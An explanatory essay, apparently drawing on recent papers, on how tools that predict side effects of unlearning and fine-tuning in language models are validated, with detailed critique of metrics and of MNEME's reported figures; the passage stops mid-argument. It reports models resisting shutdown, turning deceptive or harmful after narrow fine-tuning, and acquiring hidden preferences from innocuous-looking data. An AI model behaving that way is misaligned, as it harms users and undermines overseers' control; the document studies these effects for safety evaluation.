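# Validating tools that predict the side effects of changing a language model when benchmarks are the only check

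## What is a side-effect prediction, and what is it checked against?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Developers usually change a model after its first training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. They may also apply unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour, or edit single facts. An intervention is any deliberate change of this kind to a trained model. A side effect is an unintended change in the model's behaviour caused by an intervention. A side-effect tool is an automated method for working out which behaviours an intervention has changed or will change.

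In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) made several models unlearn hazardous biology, such as knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon, and then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In one model, Llama-3-8B, accuracy on college chemistry fell from 45 to 39 percent, although the unlearning was not meant to affect chemistry. The usual explanation is that a model stores related subjects in overlapping internal representations, so suppressing one disturbs the other. Accuracy on professional law fell slightly further, from 49 to 42 percent, and the reason for that drop is much less obvious.

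A side effect can be a change in behavior as well as a loss of knowledge. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that removing a Mistral model's tendency to refuse cybersecurity requests also changed its refusals on a separate set of safety topics. Kassem and colleagues also examined a model that became highly compliant with harmful instructions after fine-tuning on ten hand-written examples, none openly toxic.

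### What makes an effect a "side" effect

Whether a drop in a score counts as a side effect depends on what the developers wanted to remove. In the same Llama model, the virology score fell from 52 to 28 percent, about four times the drop in chemistry. Much of virology belongs to the target if the developers wanted to remove whatever could help with a bioweapon, but the same drop is damage if they wanted to remove only the dangerous parts and keep a model that a medical student could use. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), which studies how unlearning spreads to neighbouring topics, points out that some spread is unavoidable because a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments, so a clean removal would have to take those fragments too. The paper does not prescribe how much spread is acceptable, because different applications call for different trade-offs.

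Even a loss of chemistry knowledge is not clearly a side effect. Kassem and colleagues checked their unlearning with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a question set that covers biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A developer who wanted to remove all three might not mind losing some chemistry. Measurements can't settle which effects were intended, so whoever scores a tool has to write those effects down beforehand and leave those subjects out of the count. Otherwise the tool gets credit for predicting that the unlearning worked.

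Researchers use the word "prediction" for both detection, which compares the original and altered models after the intervention, and forecasting, which works before the intervention from the original model and a description of the planned change. The subtitle of Kassem and colleagues' paper uses the word "predicting", but their method is detection because it compares the original model with the altered one. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, more plainly call their own method post-hoc auditing.

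A real forecast would let a developer abandon a bad plan before carrying it out, though it has far less information to work from. Some evidence suggests that forecasts are possible. Rinberg and colleagues plotted the damage from unlearning against each topic's distance from the target, first in a Llama model and then in three other model families, and the curves were nearly identical. They conclude that the pattern depends more on the unlearning method than on the model. If so, developers could use measurements on one model to forecast the damage in the next. But all of those curves come from multiple-choice questions around one target, bioweapons biology, and a forecaster would want to know about much more than that.

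### From two scores to a label

To mark a tool's prediction right or wrong, a researcher needs an outside measure to compare it with. This measure is the criterion, and for side-effect tools it is usually a benchmark: a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The researcher runs the benchmark on the model before the intervention and again afterwards. Rinberg and colleagues write the difference as a "knowledge-delta". For a concept c, an original model θ, an altered model θ′ and a score U,

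Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

A positive Δ(c) means that the model got worse. The researcher picks a threshold t, and the category's benchmark label is "affected" if Δ(c) is at least t and "not affected" otherwise.

The choice of threshold t strongly affects how many subjects count as affected. Kassem and colleagues list the ten largest drops for another of their models, Zephyr-7B. Two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, count as affected at a threshold of ten percentage points, four at five points, and eight at three points. After biology was unlearned, college chemistry fell by four points in Zephyr and six in Llama, so a five-point threshold counts it as affected only in Llama. Kassem and colleagues describe some subjects as "truly degraded" but give no numerical cut-off. This kind of label also records only declines, so it misses changes that make a model better at something or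 more likely to do it.

### Counting hits and misses

Once every category has a label, we can score a tool by counting. The table below uses invented scores for ten subjects after biology unlearning. It leaves out biology because that was the target, and it uses a threshold of five points.

| Subject | Before (%) | After (%) | Benchmark label | Tool's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
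| Chemistry | 45 | 39 | affected | affected | true positive |
| Medicine | 70 | 52 | affected | affected | true positive |
| Nutrition | 74 | 60 | affected | affected | true positive |
| Computer security | 65 | 58 | affected | not affected | false negative |
| Physics | 50 | 47 | not affected | affected | false positive |
| Law | 49 | 46 | not affected | affected | false positive |
| History | 72 | 71 | not affected | not affected | true negative |
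| Economics | 61 | 60 | not affected | not affected | true negative |
| Mathematics | 38 | 38 | not affected | not affected | true negative |
| Philosophy | 66 | 67 | not affected | not affected | true negative |

A true positive is a category that the tool flags and the benchmark labels affected. A false positive is one that the tool flags and the benchmark labels unaffected. From the counts come the usual measures:

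- Prevalence is the share of categories that carry the label "affected", here 4 of 10, or 40 percent. It describes the test set and has nothing to do with the tool.
- Accuracy is the share of all categories on which tool and label agree: 7 of 10, or 70 percent.
- Precision is the share of the tool's flags that the labels confirm: 3 of 5, or 60 percent.
- Recall is the share of affected categories that the tool flags: 3 of 4, or 75 percent.
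- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67 percent.

Authors do not always use these terms this way. In their unlearning experiment, Kassem and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of degraded subjects that their tool found, which is recall.

Prevalence, the share of subjects that are affected, determines how well a useless tool can score. Four of the ten subjects in the table are affected, so a tool that flags all ten gets perfect recall, 40 percent accuracy and an F1 of 57 percent. If nine were affected, the same tool would reach 90 percent accuracy and an F1 of 95 percent without examining the model. The threshold for counting a subject as affected also changes the scores. Raising it from five points to seven makes chemistry unaffected, which lowers the precision of the tool being tested from 60 to 40 percent even though its output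 is the same.

### Criteria and their faults

Psychologists have long validated tests this way. The designer of an aptitude test gives it to a group of people and correlates their scores with an independent measure of what the test should predict, such as job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this criterion-oriented validation. They call the validity predictive when the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent when both are measured at about the same time. By these definitions, a tool that compares two finished models can show only concurrent validity, even if its makers call its output a prediction.

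Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure agrees with, or predicts, a criterion that people already have reason to trust. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on job performance in the US armed forces, the implications of a validity study depend first on the quality of the criterion and only second on the strength of the correlation. The services had been checking their aptitude tests against training grades because the grades were credible, reasonably reliable and available. Researchers use benchmarks for much the same reasons.

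Training grades had two faults. They came mostly from written tests, so they probably depended on verbal ability more than the job itself did. This is called criterion contamination, where something that does not belong in the criterion influences it. The grades could also leave out the handling of equipment, which might be crucial to the job. A criterion that fails to cover part of what the test is supposed to predict has criterion deficiency.

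The test being validated can itself contaminate the measure it is checked against. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee scored high on a test and then rates that employee's work. A researcher who reads a tool's output before deciding which subjects count as degraded is in the same position. As a precaution, Kassem and colleagues fixed their tool's categories before matching them to MMLU subjects.

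Edward Cureton's 1950 paper "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney" is about a related trap. The psychologist Hal Pashler drew attention to it in a letter reprinted in *A longstanding principle in statistics* (Gelman, 2009). Cureton asked what a validity figure is worth when the tester computes it on the same data used to choose the test items. A researcher who tries several settings of a tool, keeps the one that best fits the MMLU labels, and then reports that fit should expect the result to overstate the tool's accuracy.

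The terms for criterion faults go back to Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), in which they wrote that psychologists insisted on validation but gave "little attention and less effort" to constructing criteria. SIOP lists two further faults from the same paper, unequal scale units and improper weighting, and MMLU drops can have both. Guessing yields 25 percent on a four-option test, and the unlearned Llama model scored 26 percent on professional medicine, so its score there could hardly show further damage. Weighting is a problem because MMLU has separate subjects for professional medicine, college medicine, clinical knowledge and medical genetics. All four are among Llama's ten largest drops, so a tool that detects one broad loss of medical knowledge can be credited with four correct predictions.

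Following Brogden and Taylor, the National Research Council judged contamination most serious when the stray influence also correlates with the predictor, and deficiency most serious when the missing part is related to what the predictor measures. The point about deficiency is especially relevant to side-effect tools, because much of their purpose is to find what benchmarks leave out.

The criterion stands in for what people actually care about, which is a construct. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the idea also applies to models. Knowledge of chemistry, for example, is a construct that a score on college chemistry questions is assumed to reflect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes the same point about mathematics, where users care whether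 a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on any particular benchmark. For a side-effect tool, the ideal criterion would be a complete list of the unintended changes across every use the model will ever have. Nobody can compile that list, so benchmarks are used instead.

### The central difficulty

Researchers want side-effect tools because benchmarks can miss side effects. Pope and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks measure what their designers chose in advance, so they are poor at finding unexpected changes. Many behavioural tests also reduce an answer to a single word, such as "yes" or "no", and so miss differences in how two models hedge or justify the same answer. Earlier work scored eight unlearning methods on MMLU and reported minimal loss. Rinberg and colleagues tested the same eight with finer-grained questions and found that two of them, TAR and GradDiff, had steeply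 lowered accuracy even on topics far from the target. Yet Kassem and colleagues use MMLU as the "ground truth" for validating their tool.

This makes a disagreement between tool and benchmark hard to interpret. In the table above, the tool flags physics but the benchmark shows too small a drop, so physics is counted as a false positive. The tool may have been wrong, or the model's explanations of physics may have become worse in a way that multiple-choice questions cannot detect, in which case the label is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same problem in psychology. When two tests that should agree do not, they wrote, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in one test, in the other or in the definition of the construct. They imagined a psychologist who treats counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's rating.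 The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he had straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots.

A prediction and a benchmark can also agree and both be misleading about what the model has lost. Suppose that after the unlearning, a model has trouble processing any passage that contains biochemical terms. Its score on chemistry questions drops because some of them contain such terms. A tool that examines how the model processes text detects the same problem and predicts a side effect on chemistry. The prediction is then counted as a true positive, even though the model may have lost no knowledge of chemistry.

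A researcher also cannot simply turn to a benchmark of proven validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so comparing two of them may only test one invalid measure against another. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe trying to check every criterion against a more ultimate one.

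They did not think the position was hopeless, and gave the thermometer as an example. People first accepted mercury as a measure of heat because its expansion roughly matched what they felt by touch, which is a very fallible criterion. People came to trust the thermometer because of other evidence: different observers got the same readings, samples of one material melted at nearly the same point on the scale, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands when heated. A side-effect tool that has only been shown to agree with MMLU is like a thermometer that has only been checked against touch.

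## How do the tools work, and where do their labels come from?

Several side-effect tools examine a model's internals instead of its answers. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The numbers are called activations, and the list is called a hidden state. An intervention changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations afterwards. It is hard to work out what those differences mean for the model's behaviour.

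### Comparing two models from the inside

Kassem and colleagues' tool, MNEME ("Model diffiNg for Evaluating Mechanistic Effects"), needs the weights of both the original and the altered model, but not the data used in the intervention. That suits outside auditors, since developers often keep their fine-tuning data private.

The researchers run both models on the same general text, about 200 million tokens, and record their activations at layer 14. For unlearned models, the text comes from the Pile, a large and varied collection of writing. For models fine-tuned on conversations, it comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

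Raw activations are hard to read because a single number in the list may respond to several unrelated concepts. Kassem and colleagues therefore train a crosscoder, a small neural network that redescribes the activations of both models using one shared list of features. Ideally each feature stands for a single concept, such as religion or chemical reactions. An encoder E reads the original model's activations a and the altered model's activations a′ together and gives every feature a strength:

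z = TopK(E[a; a′])

Here z is the list of strengths, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero. The list has roughly 100,000 features, of which the crosscoder keeps 100 for any one input. Two decoders, D and D′, then rebuild the activations of each model from the same z:

â = zD and â′ = zD′

Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimize the total error, ‖a − â‖² + ‖a′ − â′‖², plus a small term that keeps features from falling out of use. Both models share z, so any difference between the two rebuilt activations must come from the decoders. Row j of each decoder holds what feature j contributes in that model. If unlearning has removed a feature, its row in D′ should be close to zero while its row in D is not.

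The next step, latent scaling, measures how much each feature has changed. The researchers leave feature j out of the reconstruction and calculate how much of it they must put back to match the real activations:

βⱼ = the value of β that minimises ‖h − ĥ₋ⱼ − βdⱼ‖²

In this formula, h is the real activation, ĥ₋ⱼ is the reconstruction without feature j, and dⱼ is the feature's row in the decoder. They compute βⱼ once for each model. If βⱼ were 1.0 in the original model and 0.3 in the altered one, that would mean the intervention had suppressed the feature. A rise would mean it had amplified the feature. In the unlearning experiment, they instead compared the lengths of the decoder rows, a simpler method that already separated the features well.

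At this point a feature is only a position in a list. To name it, the researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, write a short description of what the passages share. A language model then shortens the description to a word or two, and the researchers match that label to the MMLU subject closest in meaning.

The naming step is the least precise part of the method. In one of the paper's examples, a feature whose description mentions numbers, codes and abbreviations in formal or technical text, such as laws and court cases, is labeled "law". MNEME could therefore flag law because an intervention weakened the model's handling of abbreviations, which has little to do with law. Kassem and colleagues also do not explain how many changed features it takes to flag a subject. With about 100,000 features and only 57 subjects, a low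 threshold could flag nearly every subject.

### What counts as the truth for MNEME

The labels are the subjects in which a model's accuracy fell. They come from MMLU for unlearned models and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam, for a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. Both sets are computed from test answers without the crosscoder, so they are at least independent of the tool.

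Training on insecure code is better known for a different side effect, emergent misalignment, where the model starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. A knowledge exam can't detect this, so Kassem and colleagues built a second set of labels. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each feature description with either prompts from the misalignment test or the model's responses, and asked whether the two matched. For example, they paired a feature about the word "bomb" with a prompt about wishing to make a bomb. Separately, they used latent scaling to find which features the fine-tuning had amplified. The tool's score is the overlap between the amplified features and the matched ones.

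This second procedure has a serious weakness, criterion contamination, because both sets consist of MNEME's own features. If the crosscoder has no feature for some harmful behaviour, that behaviour appears in neither set, and missing it doesn't lower the tool's score. The same weakness affects the tests on models that became too compliant after apparently harmless fine-tuning. So MNEME has an independent criterion for lost knowledge but not for harmful behaviour, which usually worries safety researchers more.

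### Imitating the training before it happens

MNEME can only be used once the altered model exists. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Manipulating Data Features, a method meant to use the original model and the training data to forecast the effect of fine-tuning.

Their main test cases come from an effect called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a model to love pandas and have it produce ordinary-looking data, such as continuations of number lists. They remove anything that hints at pandas and train another model on what remains. The second model can come to prefer pandas too. One training example continues the list 195, 323, 338 with 343, 358, 373, and no reader would guess that it was related to an animal.

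The method begins by running the original model over the n training examples. At each layer, the researchers save the hidden state hᵢ of the last token of example i, which they treat as a summary of the whole example. They then take the average:

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Next they put test questions to the original model. While it processes each question, they add the average to its activations a at every layer:

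ã = a + αm

The number α controls how strongly the training data influences the answers. None of the model's weights change. The forecast is the rate at which the unwanted behaviour appears in the answers. For the panda data and the model Qwen3-14B, producing the forecast took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 seconds for real fine-tuning.

The method rests on the idea that hidden states carry faint traces of a bias even when the text does not mention it. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by converting hidden states into word probabilities and comparing data that induces a preference for New York City with ordinary data. The probability of the city's name was about the same for both near the start of each text, but higher for the biased data further in.

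But the average also includes ordinary features of the training data, such as its format and subject matter. Steering, a related technique, deals with this by subtracting the average for examples without a trait from the average for examples with it. Manipulating Data Features has no comparison set to subtract, so a shift in the answers could come from the hidden bias or from the general style of the data.

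The forecast also depends heavily on α. In one safety test, the original model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of the prompts. The forecast was 46.9 percent with α at 1, 52.1 percent with α at 2, and 1.1 percent with α at 3. Wang and colleagues found that large values of α make the model produce repetitive nonsense, which would explain the drop. They searched values between 0 and 8, and the paper describes the final choice both as the "best result" in that range and as the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, the choice has the problem that Cureton described. Taking the largest workable value avoids that problem but raises the forecast, because a larger α tends to produce more of the behaviour until the text becomes incoherent.

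Wang and colleagues get their ground-truth labels by fine-tuning the model and measuring the result. To measure a preference, they ask questions such as what the model's favourite animal is, sample ten answers to each, and calculate the share that name the target. To measure safety, they give the model 200 prompts from SafeEdit, a collection of attacks meant to draw out unsafe answers, and use a classifier to decide which responses are unsafe.

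Labels from real training are much more reliable than anyone's opinion of the data, but the forecast and the label use the same questions and scoring rule. If the classifier mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for an unsafe one, the error can raise both rates and make the forecast look better than it is. This would be a method effect, which is agreement that comes from how two things are measured.

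The paper also rounds off small changes in the preference tests. It reports the original rate when fine-tuning shifts a preference by less than a set threshold, and zero when the forecast shift is below the threshold. The threshold varies between models and tasks, and the paper does not list its values, so readers can't check how many near misses the rounding hides.

This method also requires somebody to name the side effect in advance. A developer can use it to find out whether a dataset will make a model prefer pandas, but only if they think to test for that preference.

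### Training a model to describe its own changes

Another approach is to ask the altered model what has changed. Models do this badly without help, so researchers have developed introspection adapters, small added modules trained on many altered models to make a model describe its own changes. Researchers trained earlier adapters on models in which they had deliberately implanted a behaviour, so they knew the correct description from the start. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, wanted an adapter that could also report unplanned changes.

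Their design relies on a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights beside them. For an input x, the output of a layer is the original part plus a correction:

h = W₀x + Δh

W₀ holds the original weights, and Δh is the correction that fine-tuning has added. A standard introspection adapter adds a third term, BAx, where A and B are small trained matrices. That term depends only on the input x, so the adapter has no direct access to the correction in that layer. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter takes the correction as an input of its own:

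h = W₀x + B[A₁ · LN(W₀x); A₂ · LN(Δh)]

LN stands for layer normalisation, which puts the two parts on a comparable scale. A₁ and A₂ each compress one part to eight numbers. The semicolon means that the two short lists are joined, and B expands the result to the layer's full size. After training, a user asks the model how its safety behaviour has changed for a topic such as malware, and the model generates an answer such as "slightly riskier".

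In this formula the correction Δh no longer has its own term, so fine-tuning affects the answer only through the new module. Calling this "introspection" may therefore be generous, because the answer comes from a network trained to read the correction, not from the fine-tuned model in its normal state. The method also requires the correction to be available separately, so it doesn't apply directly to a model whose original weights have all been retrained.

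To obtain labels, Yoshida and colleagues downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, 121 built on Qwen3-14B and 92 on Gemma3-12B. Judging by their names, these range from medical and legal assistants to a tweet generator and a model that talks like a pirate. The researchers gave them, and the two original models, 1,523 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks, sorted into 13 categories. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored every answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The score for category c is the average over its prompts, and the shift is the difference between the altered and the original model:

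Δe(c) = e(θ′, c) − e(θ, c)

A positive shift means the model complies more with harmful requests. Shifts smaller than 0.08 in either direction get the label "largely unchanged". Shifts from 0.08 up to 0.60 are labelled "slightly" riskier or safer, and shifts of 0.60 or more are labelled "substantially" riskier or safer.

The same cut-off is much easier to cross in categories with few prompts. Political persuasion has only 20, so a single answer moving from a score of 1 to a score of 3 raises the average by 0.10, which is enough to change the label to "slightly riskier". Violence has 327 prompts, so its scores would have to rise by a total of 27 points to get the same label. Yoshida and colleagues kept four categories out of training to test whether the adapter could handle new topics. Three of those four have 35 prompts or fewer, so their test results depend on some of the least reliable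 labels.

Some of the labels probably do not describe side effects. Several of the listed models have "direct-refusal" or "thinksafe" in their names, which suggests that their makers trained them to refuse harmful requests. If such a model becomes safer, that is the intended effect. Yoshida and colleagues' definition of the task allows such labels, because it says only that the reported change need not be the intended one. But measuring how well the adapter detects side effects would require separating these models from the rest.

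The labels also matter more here than in the other two methods, because the adapter is trained on them. If the judge tends to score a refusal as partly compliant whenever it contains technical detail, the adapter can learn to predict that habit. The test will then count those predictions as accurate, because its labels come from the same judge. MNEME's crosscoder, by contrast, is trained without any MMLU scores.

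This dependence is even stronger in a second version of the task, in which the adapted model writes a free-form report on how its behaviour has changed. GPT-5.6 Luna reads both models' answers and writes ten reference reports for each model and category. The adapter trains on reports of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna then compares the adapted model's reports with the references and gives each report separate grades from 1 to 5 for coverage and precision. A high grade shows that the report resembles what GPT-5.6 Luna would have written, but the report's accuracy also depends on how well GPT-5.6 Luna reads the answers.

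### Forecasting from the text alone

Two other recent approaches make forecasts without using the target model's activations. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) predict the damage from unlearning by comparing the set of passages that a developer wants the model to forget with a set that it should still handle well. They describe each pair of sets with 80 numbers, including passage length, vocabulary variety and how close the two sets are in meaning. A standard regression model then learns to predict the damage from these numbers.

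Their measure of damage is based on perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. If unlearning multiplies perplexity by r(f) on the text to be forgotten and by r(e) on the other text, the damage ratio is

ρ = log r(e) / log r(f)

If perplexity rises fourfold on the text to be forgotten and doubles on the other text, ρ is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. A value near zero means that the unlearning was selective, and a value of 1 means that perplexity rose by the same factor on both texts. Because ρ is a ratio, an intervention that hardly changes the model can have the same value as a destructive one.

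To get the true values, the researchers ran the unlearning on 100 sets of Wikipedia passages, for each of two models and three unlearning methods. They trained the regression model on nine subject areas and ran the final test on a tenth. These labels don't depend on a fixed list of exam subjects, so they avoid some of MMLU's gaps, but perplexity is itself a stand-in for what a user would notice. Su and colleagues checked this in one setting by writing multiple-choice questions about the passages. On text from unrelated subject areas, perplexity had more than doubled, while accuracy had fallen by only 2.9 percentage points. With a five-point threshold for accuracy, the benchmark label would be "not affected", so whether this counts as a side effect depends on which measure the researcher picks.

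A simpler approach is to show the training data to a strong language model and ask what training on it will do. To test such forecasts, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built 6,575 small datasets that look more or less ordinary but cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century. To label a dataset, they fine-tuned a small model on it and had an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score the model's answers against a written description of the behaviour. The dataset counts as causing the behaviour if the average score exceeds the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the original model.

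Their results depend heavily on which answers count as correct. In 57 percent of trials on 64 datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause. Guessing among the eight possible behaviours would score 12.5 percent. The researchers then found that most datasets cause several of these behaviours, so they accepted any behaviour that the dataset causes as correct. This raised the model's score to 86 percent and the score for guessing to 50 percent. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets cause. A predictor can therefore score well under the second rule just by naming a common side effect.

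Ye and colleagues also found that repeating the training on some datasets does not produce the same side effect, so the labels for those datasets describe one training run rather than a stable fact about the data. Every dataset in the collection has a side effect, so there are no harmless datasets to serve as negative controls for measuring how often a predictor raises a false alarm.

Unlike the other tools, Pope and colleagues' auditing method describes possible differences between two models in words and tests them statistically. The others compare as follows.

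| Tool | Access needed | Output | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNEME, Kassem and colleagues | Weights of the original and altered models; general text | Amplified and suppressed features, matched to subjects or harmful behaviours | Falls in MMLU or MMLU-Pro accuracy; for harmful behaviour, an LLM's matching of the tool's own features to prompts and responses |
| Manipulating Data Features, Wang and colleagues | Weights of the original model; training data; a named behaviour to test for | Forecast rate of that behaviour | Rates of bias or unsafe answers after real fine-tuning |
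| Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter, Yoshida and colleagues | Weights of the original model; separate fine-tuning weights; many labelled models for training | A verdict on each safety category, or a written report | An LLM judge's scores on 1,523 harmful requests; for written reports, references by the same judge |
| PreUnlearn, Su and colleagues | Text to be forgotten and text to be kept; results of earlier unlearning runs for training | Forecast ratio of unintended to intended damage | Changes in perplexity after real unlearning |
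| Language model reading the training data, Ye and colleagues | Training data only | Forecast behaviour, chosen from a list or described freely | An LLM judge's scores after real fine-tuning of a small model |

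## What do the published accuracy figures show?

In their abstract, Kassem and colleagues report that MNEME predicts side effects with "up to 95% accuracy". The figure comes from an experiment in which three models unlearned hazardous biology knowledge and MNEME's task was to flag the MMLU subjects whose scores fell.

The paper's formula defines accuracy as recall, the share of degraded subjects that MNEME flagged. False alarms don't lower this score, so a program that flagged every subject would score 100 percent. A developer relying on it would have to retest all 57 subjects, which is the work a side-effect tool is supposed to save. Readers of the June 2025 preprint could easily miss that accuracy means recall, because Kassem and colleagues added the formula only in the published version.

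The comparison with chance doesn't help much. The random baseline flags each subject with a probability of one half, so it should find about half of the degraded subjects whatever the intervention has done, and it scores 47 percent on all three models. But flagging 92 percent of subjects at random would find about 92 percent of the degraded ones, which is MNEME's score on Llama-3-8B. Ruling out the possibility that MNEME flagged most subjects indiscriminately would require the total number it flagged, which the paper doesn't report for the unlearning experiment. The paper also doesn't mention excluding virology or college biology, so part of the score may come from detecting the intended effects of unlearning rather than its side effects.

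The recall percentages suggest how many subjects counted as degraded. The text gives MNEME's recall on Zephyr-7B as 98 percent. Even if MNEME missed only one degraded subject, at least 40 of the 57 subjects must have counted as degraded, since 39 out of 40 is the smallest such fraction that rounds to 98 percent. But the tenth-largest drop in Zephyr was only 2.8 percentage points, so 30 or more of the degraded subjects would have dropped by no more than that. The bar chart of the same results shows 88 percent, which could be seven subjects out of eight, and eight subjects did fall by three points or more. These calculations assume that each percentage comes from a single count, as the paper mentions no repeated runs.

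Whether Zephyr scored 98 or 88 also affects one of the paper's explanations. Kassem and colleagues attribute a slightly lower score on their largest model, Llama-3-8B, to more entangled internal representations. If Zephyr scored 88, the lowest score belongs to a smaller model, and there is no such pattern to explain. None of the three models scored the headline figure of 95 percent, which may come from averaging 96, 98 and 92 to get 95.3.

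### Test sets with almost no unaffected cases

For the other experiments, Kassem and colleagues report F1 as well, and the coin's F1 makes it possible to work out the prevalence of affected cases, which the paper doesn't state. Call the prevalence π. A fair coin flags half of the affected cases, so its recall is ½. The cases it flags are a random sample of the whole set, so the share of them that are really affected is π, and that is its precision. Its F1 is therefore

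F1 = 2 × π × ½ / (π + ½) = π / (π + ½)

The table shows what this gives at several prevalences, next to the F1 of a program that flags everything.

| Prevalence of affected cases | F1 of a fair coin | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 62% | 89% |
| 100% | 67% | 100% |

A coin flip's F1 can't exceed two thirds, and it reaches that only when every case is affected. Kassem and colleagues report 67.0 percent for their random baseline on MMLU-Pro and 66.1 percent on the emergent-misalignment test. On the two tests of models that became too compliant, the baseline scored 65.3 percent for the model trained on the ten hand-written examples and 66.5 percent for the model trained on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers.

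The coin did not flag exactly half of the cases each time, so a slightly more general formula is better. If its recall is r, then

π = F1 × r / (2r − F1)

The reported recall of 48.7 percent for the ten-example model puts π, the share of cases where "affected" was the right answer, at about 99 percent. For the Alpaca model, a recall of 49.9 percent puts it at nearly 100 percent.

MNEME's own scores lead to the same conclusion. When a method raises no false alarms, its precision is 100 percent and its F1 depends on recall alone:

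F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

With perfect precision, recalls of 68.2, 82.2 and 92.9 percent give F1 scores of 81.1, 90.2 and 96.3. Kassem and colleagues report exactly these pairs for emergent misalignment, the ten-example model and the Alpaca model, respectively. A good detector might achieve perfect precision on a varied test set, but a coin flip can't distinguish affected cases from unaffected ones. If the coin flip also produces no false alarms, the test set had hardly any unaffected cases.

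On a test set like this, a method's score is the share of cases it flags. MNEME scored 92.9 percent on the Alpaca model because it flagged 92.9 percent of the cases. Kassem and colleagues include an "oracle", which is given the right answers, to show the highest possible score, but a program that flagged every case would match it.

The MMLU-Pro test seems to have had the same composition. As a common-sense baseline, Kassem and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict which categories would be affected. Its recall on MMLU-Pro was 46.2 percent, which is 6 out of 13. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, so most likely 13 of them counted as degraded.

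### Results that contradict each other

MNEME reports an accuracy of 92.2 percent and a recall of 63.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, but the two should be equal because the paper's formula for accuracy on this test is again the formula for recall. The recall figure is more believable because it is more consistent with the reported F1 of 74.0. With the reported precision of 91.5 percent, a recall of 63.0 percent gives an F1 of about 75, while a recall of 92.2 percent would give about 92. MNEME therefore probably missed more than a third of the degraded subjects.

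Perhaps 92.2 percent is accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all subjects on which tool and benchmark agree. With precision p and recall r, ordinary accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − r) − πr(1/p − 1)

The middle term is the share of subjects the tool missed, and the last term is the share it flagged wrongly. With MNEME's precision and recall, the formula gives an accuracy of 92.2 percent only if π is about 18 percent. If only 18 percent of subjects were degraded, the coin should have had a precision of 18 percent and an F1 of 27 percent. Its published figures are 100 and 67 percent, so no single value of π can make both rows of results correct.

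The figures also contain smaller discrepancies. On the emergent-misalignment test, the random baseline has a precision of 49.7 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Flagging half the cases at random should find about half of the affected ones, not all of them, so the two columns are probably swapped. The swap wouldn't change the prevalence calculation, because F1 treats precision and recall alike. Kassem and colleagues also give MNEME's accuracy on emergent misalignment as 50 percent in the introduction but 68.2 percent in the results table. For benign fine-tuning, the introduction gives 85 percent, while the results are 82.2 percent for the ten-example model and 92.9 percent for the Alpaca model.

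These discrepancies look like careless editing, and they don't mean that MNEME doesn't work. But they were already in the preprint and remain in the published version, which does not appear to have been corrected. Anyone citing a single accuracy figure for MNEME has to choose among the paper's conflicting figures.

### An answer key made from the tool's own output

In the tests for harmful behaviour, the answer key is the list of MNEME's own features that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched to harmful prompts or responses. A harmful habit without a feature is therefore missing from the key and can't count as a miss, which can inflate recall. Suppose that fine-tuning gives a model ten new harmful habits, and the crosscoder has a feature for only six of them. If Gemini matches all six and latent scaling marks five as amplified, the reported recall is 5 out of 6, or 83 percent. Recall against all ten habits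 would be 50 percent.

With one feature for each habit, the relation is

true recall = coverage × reported recall

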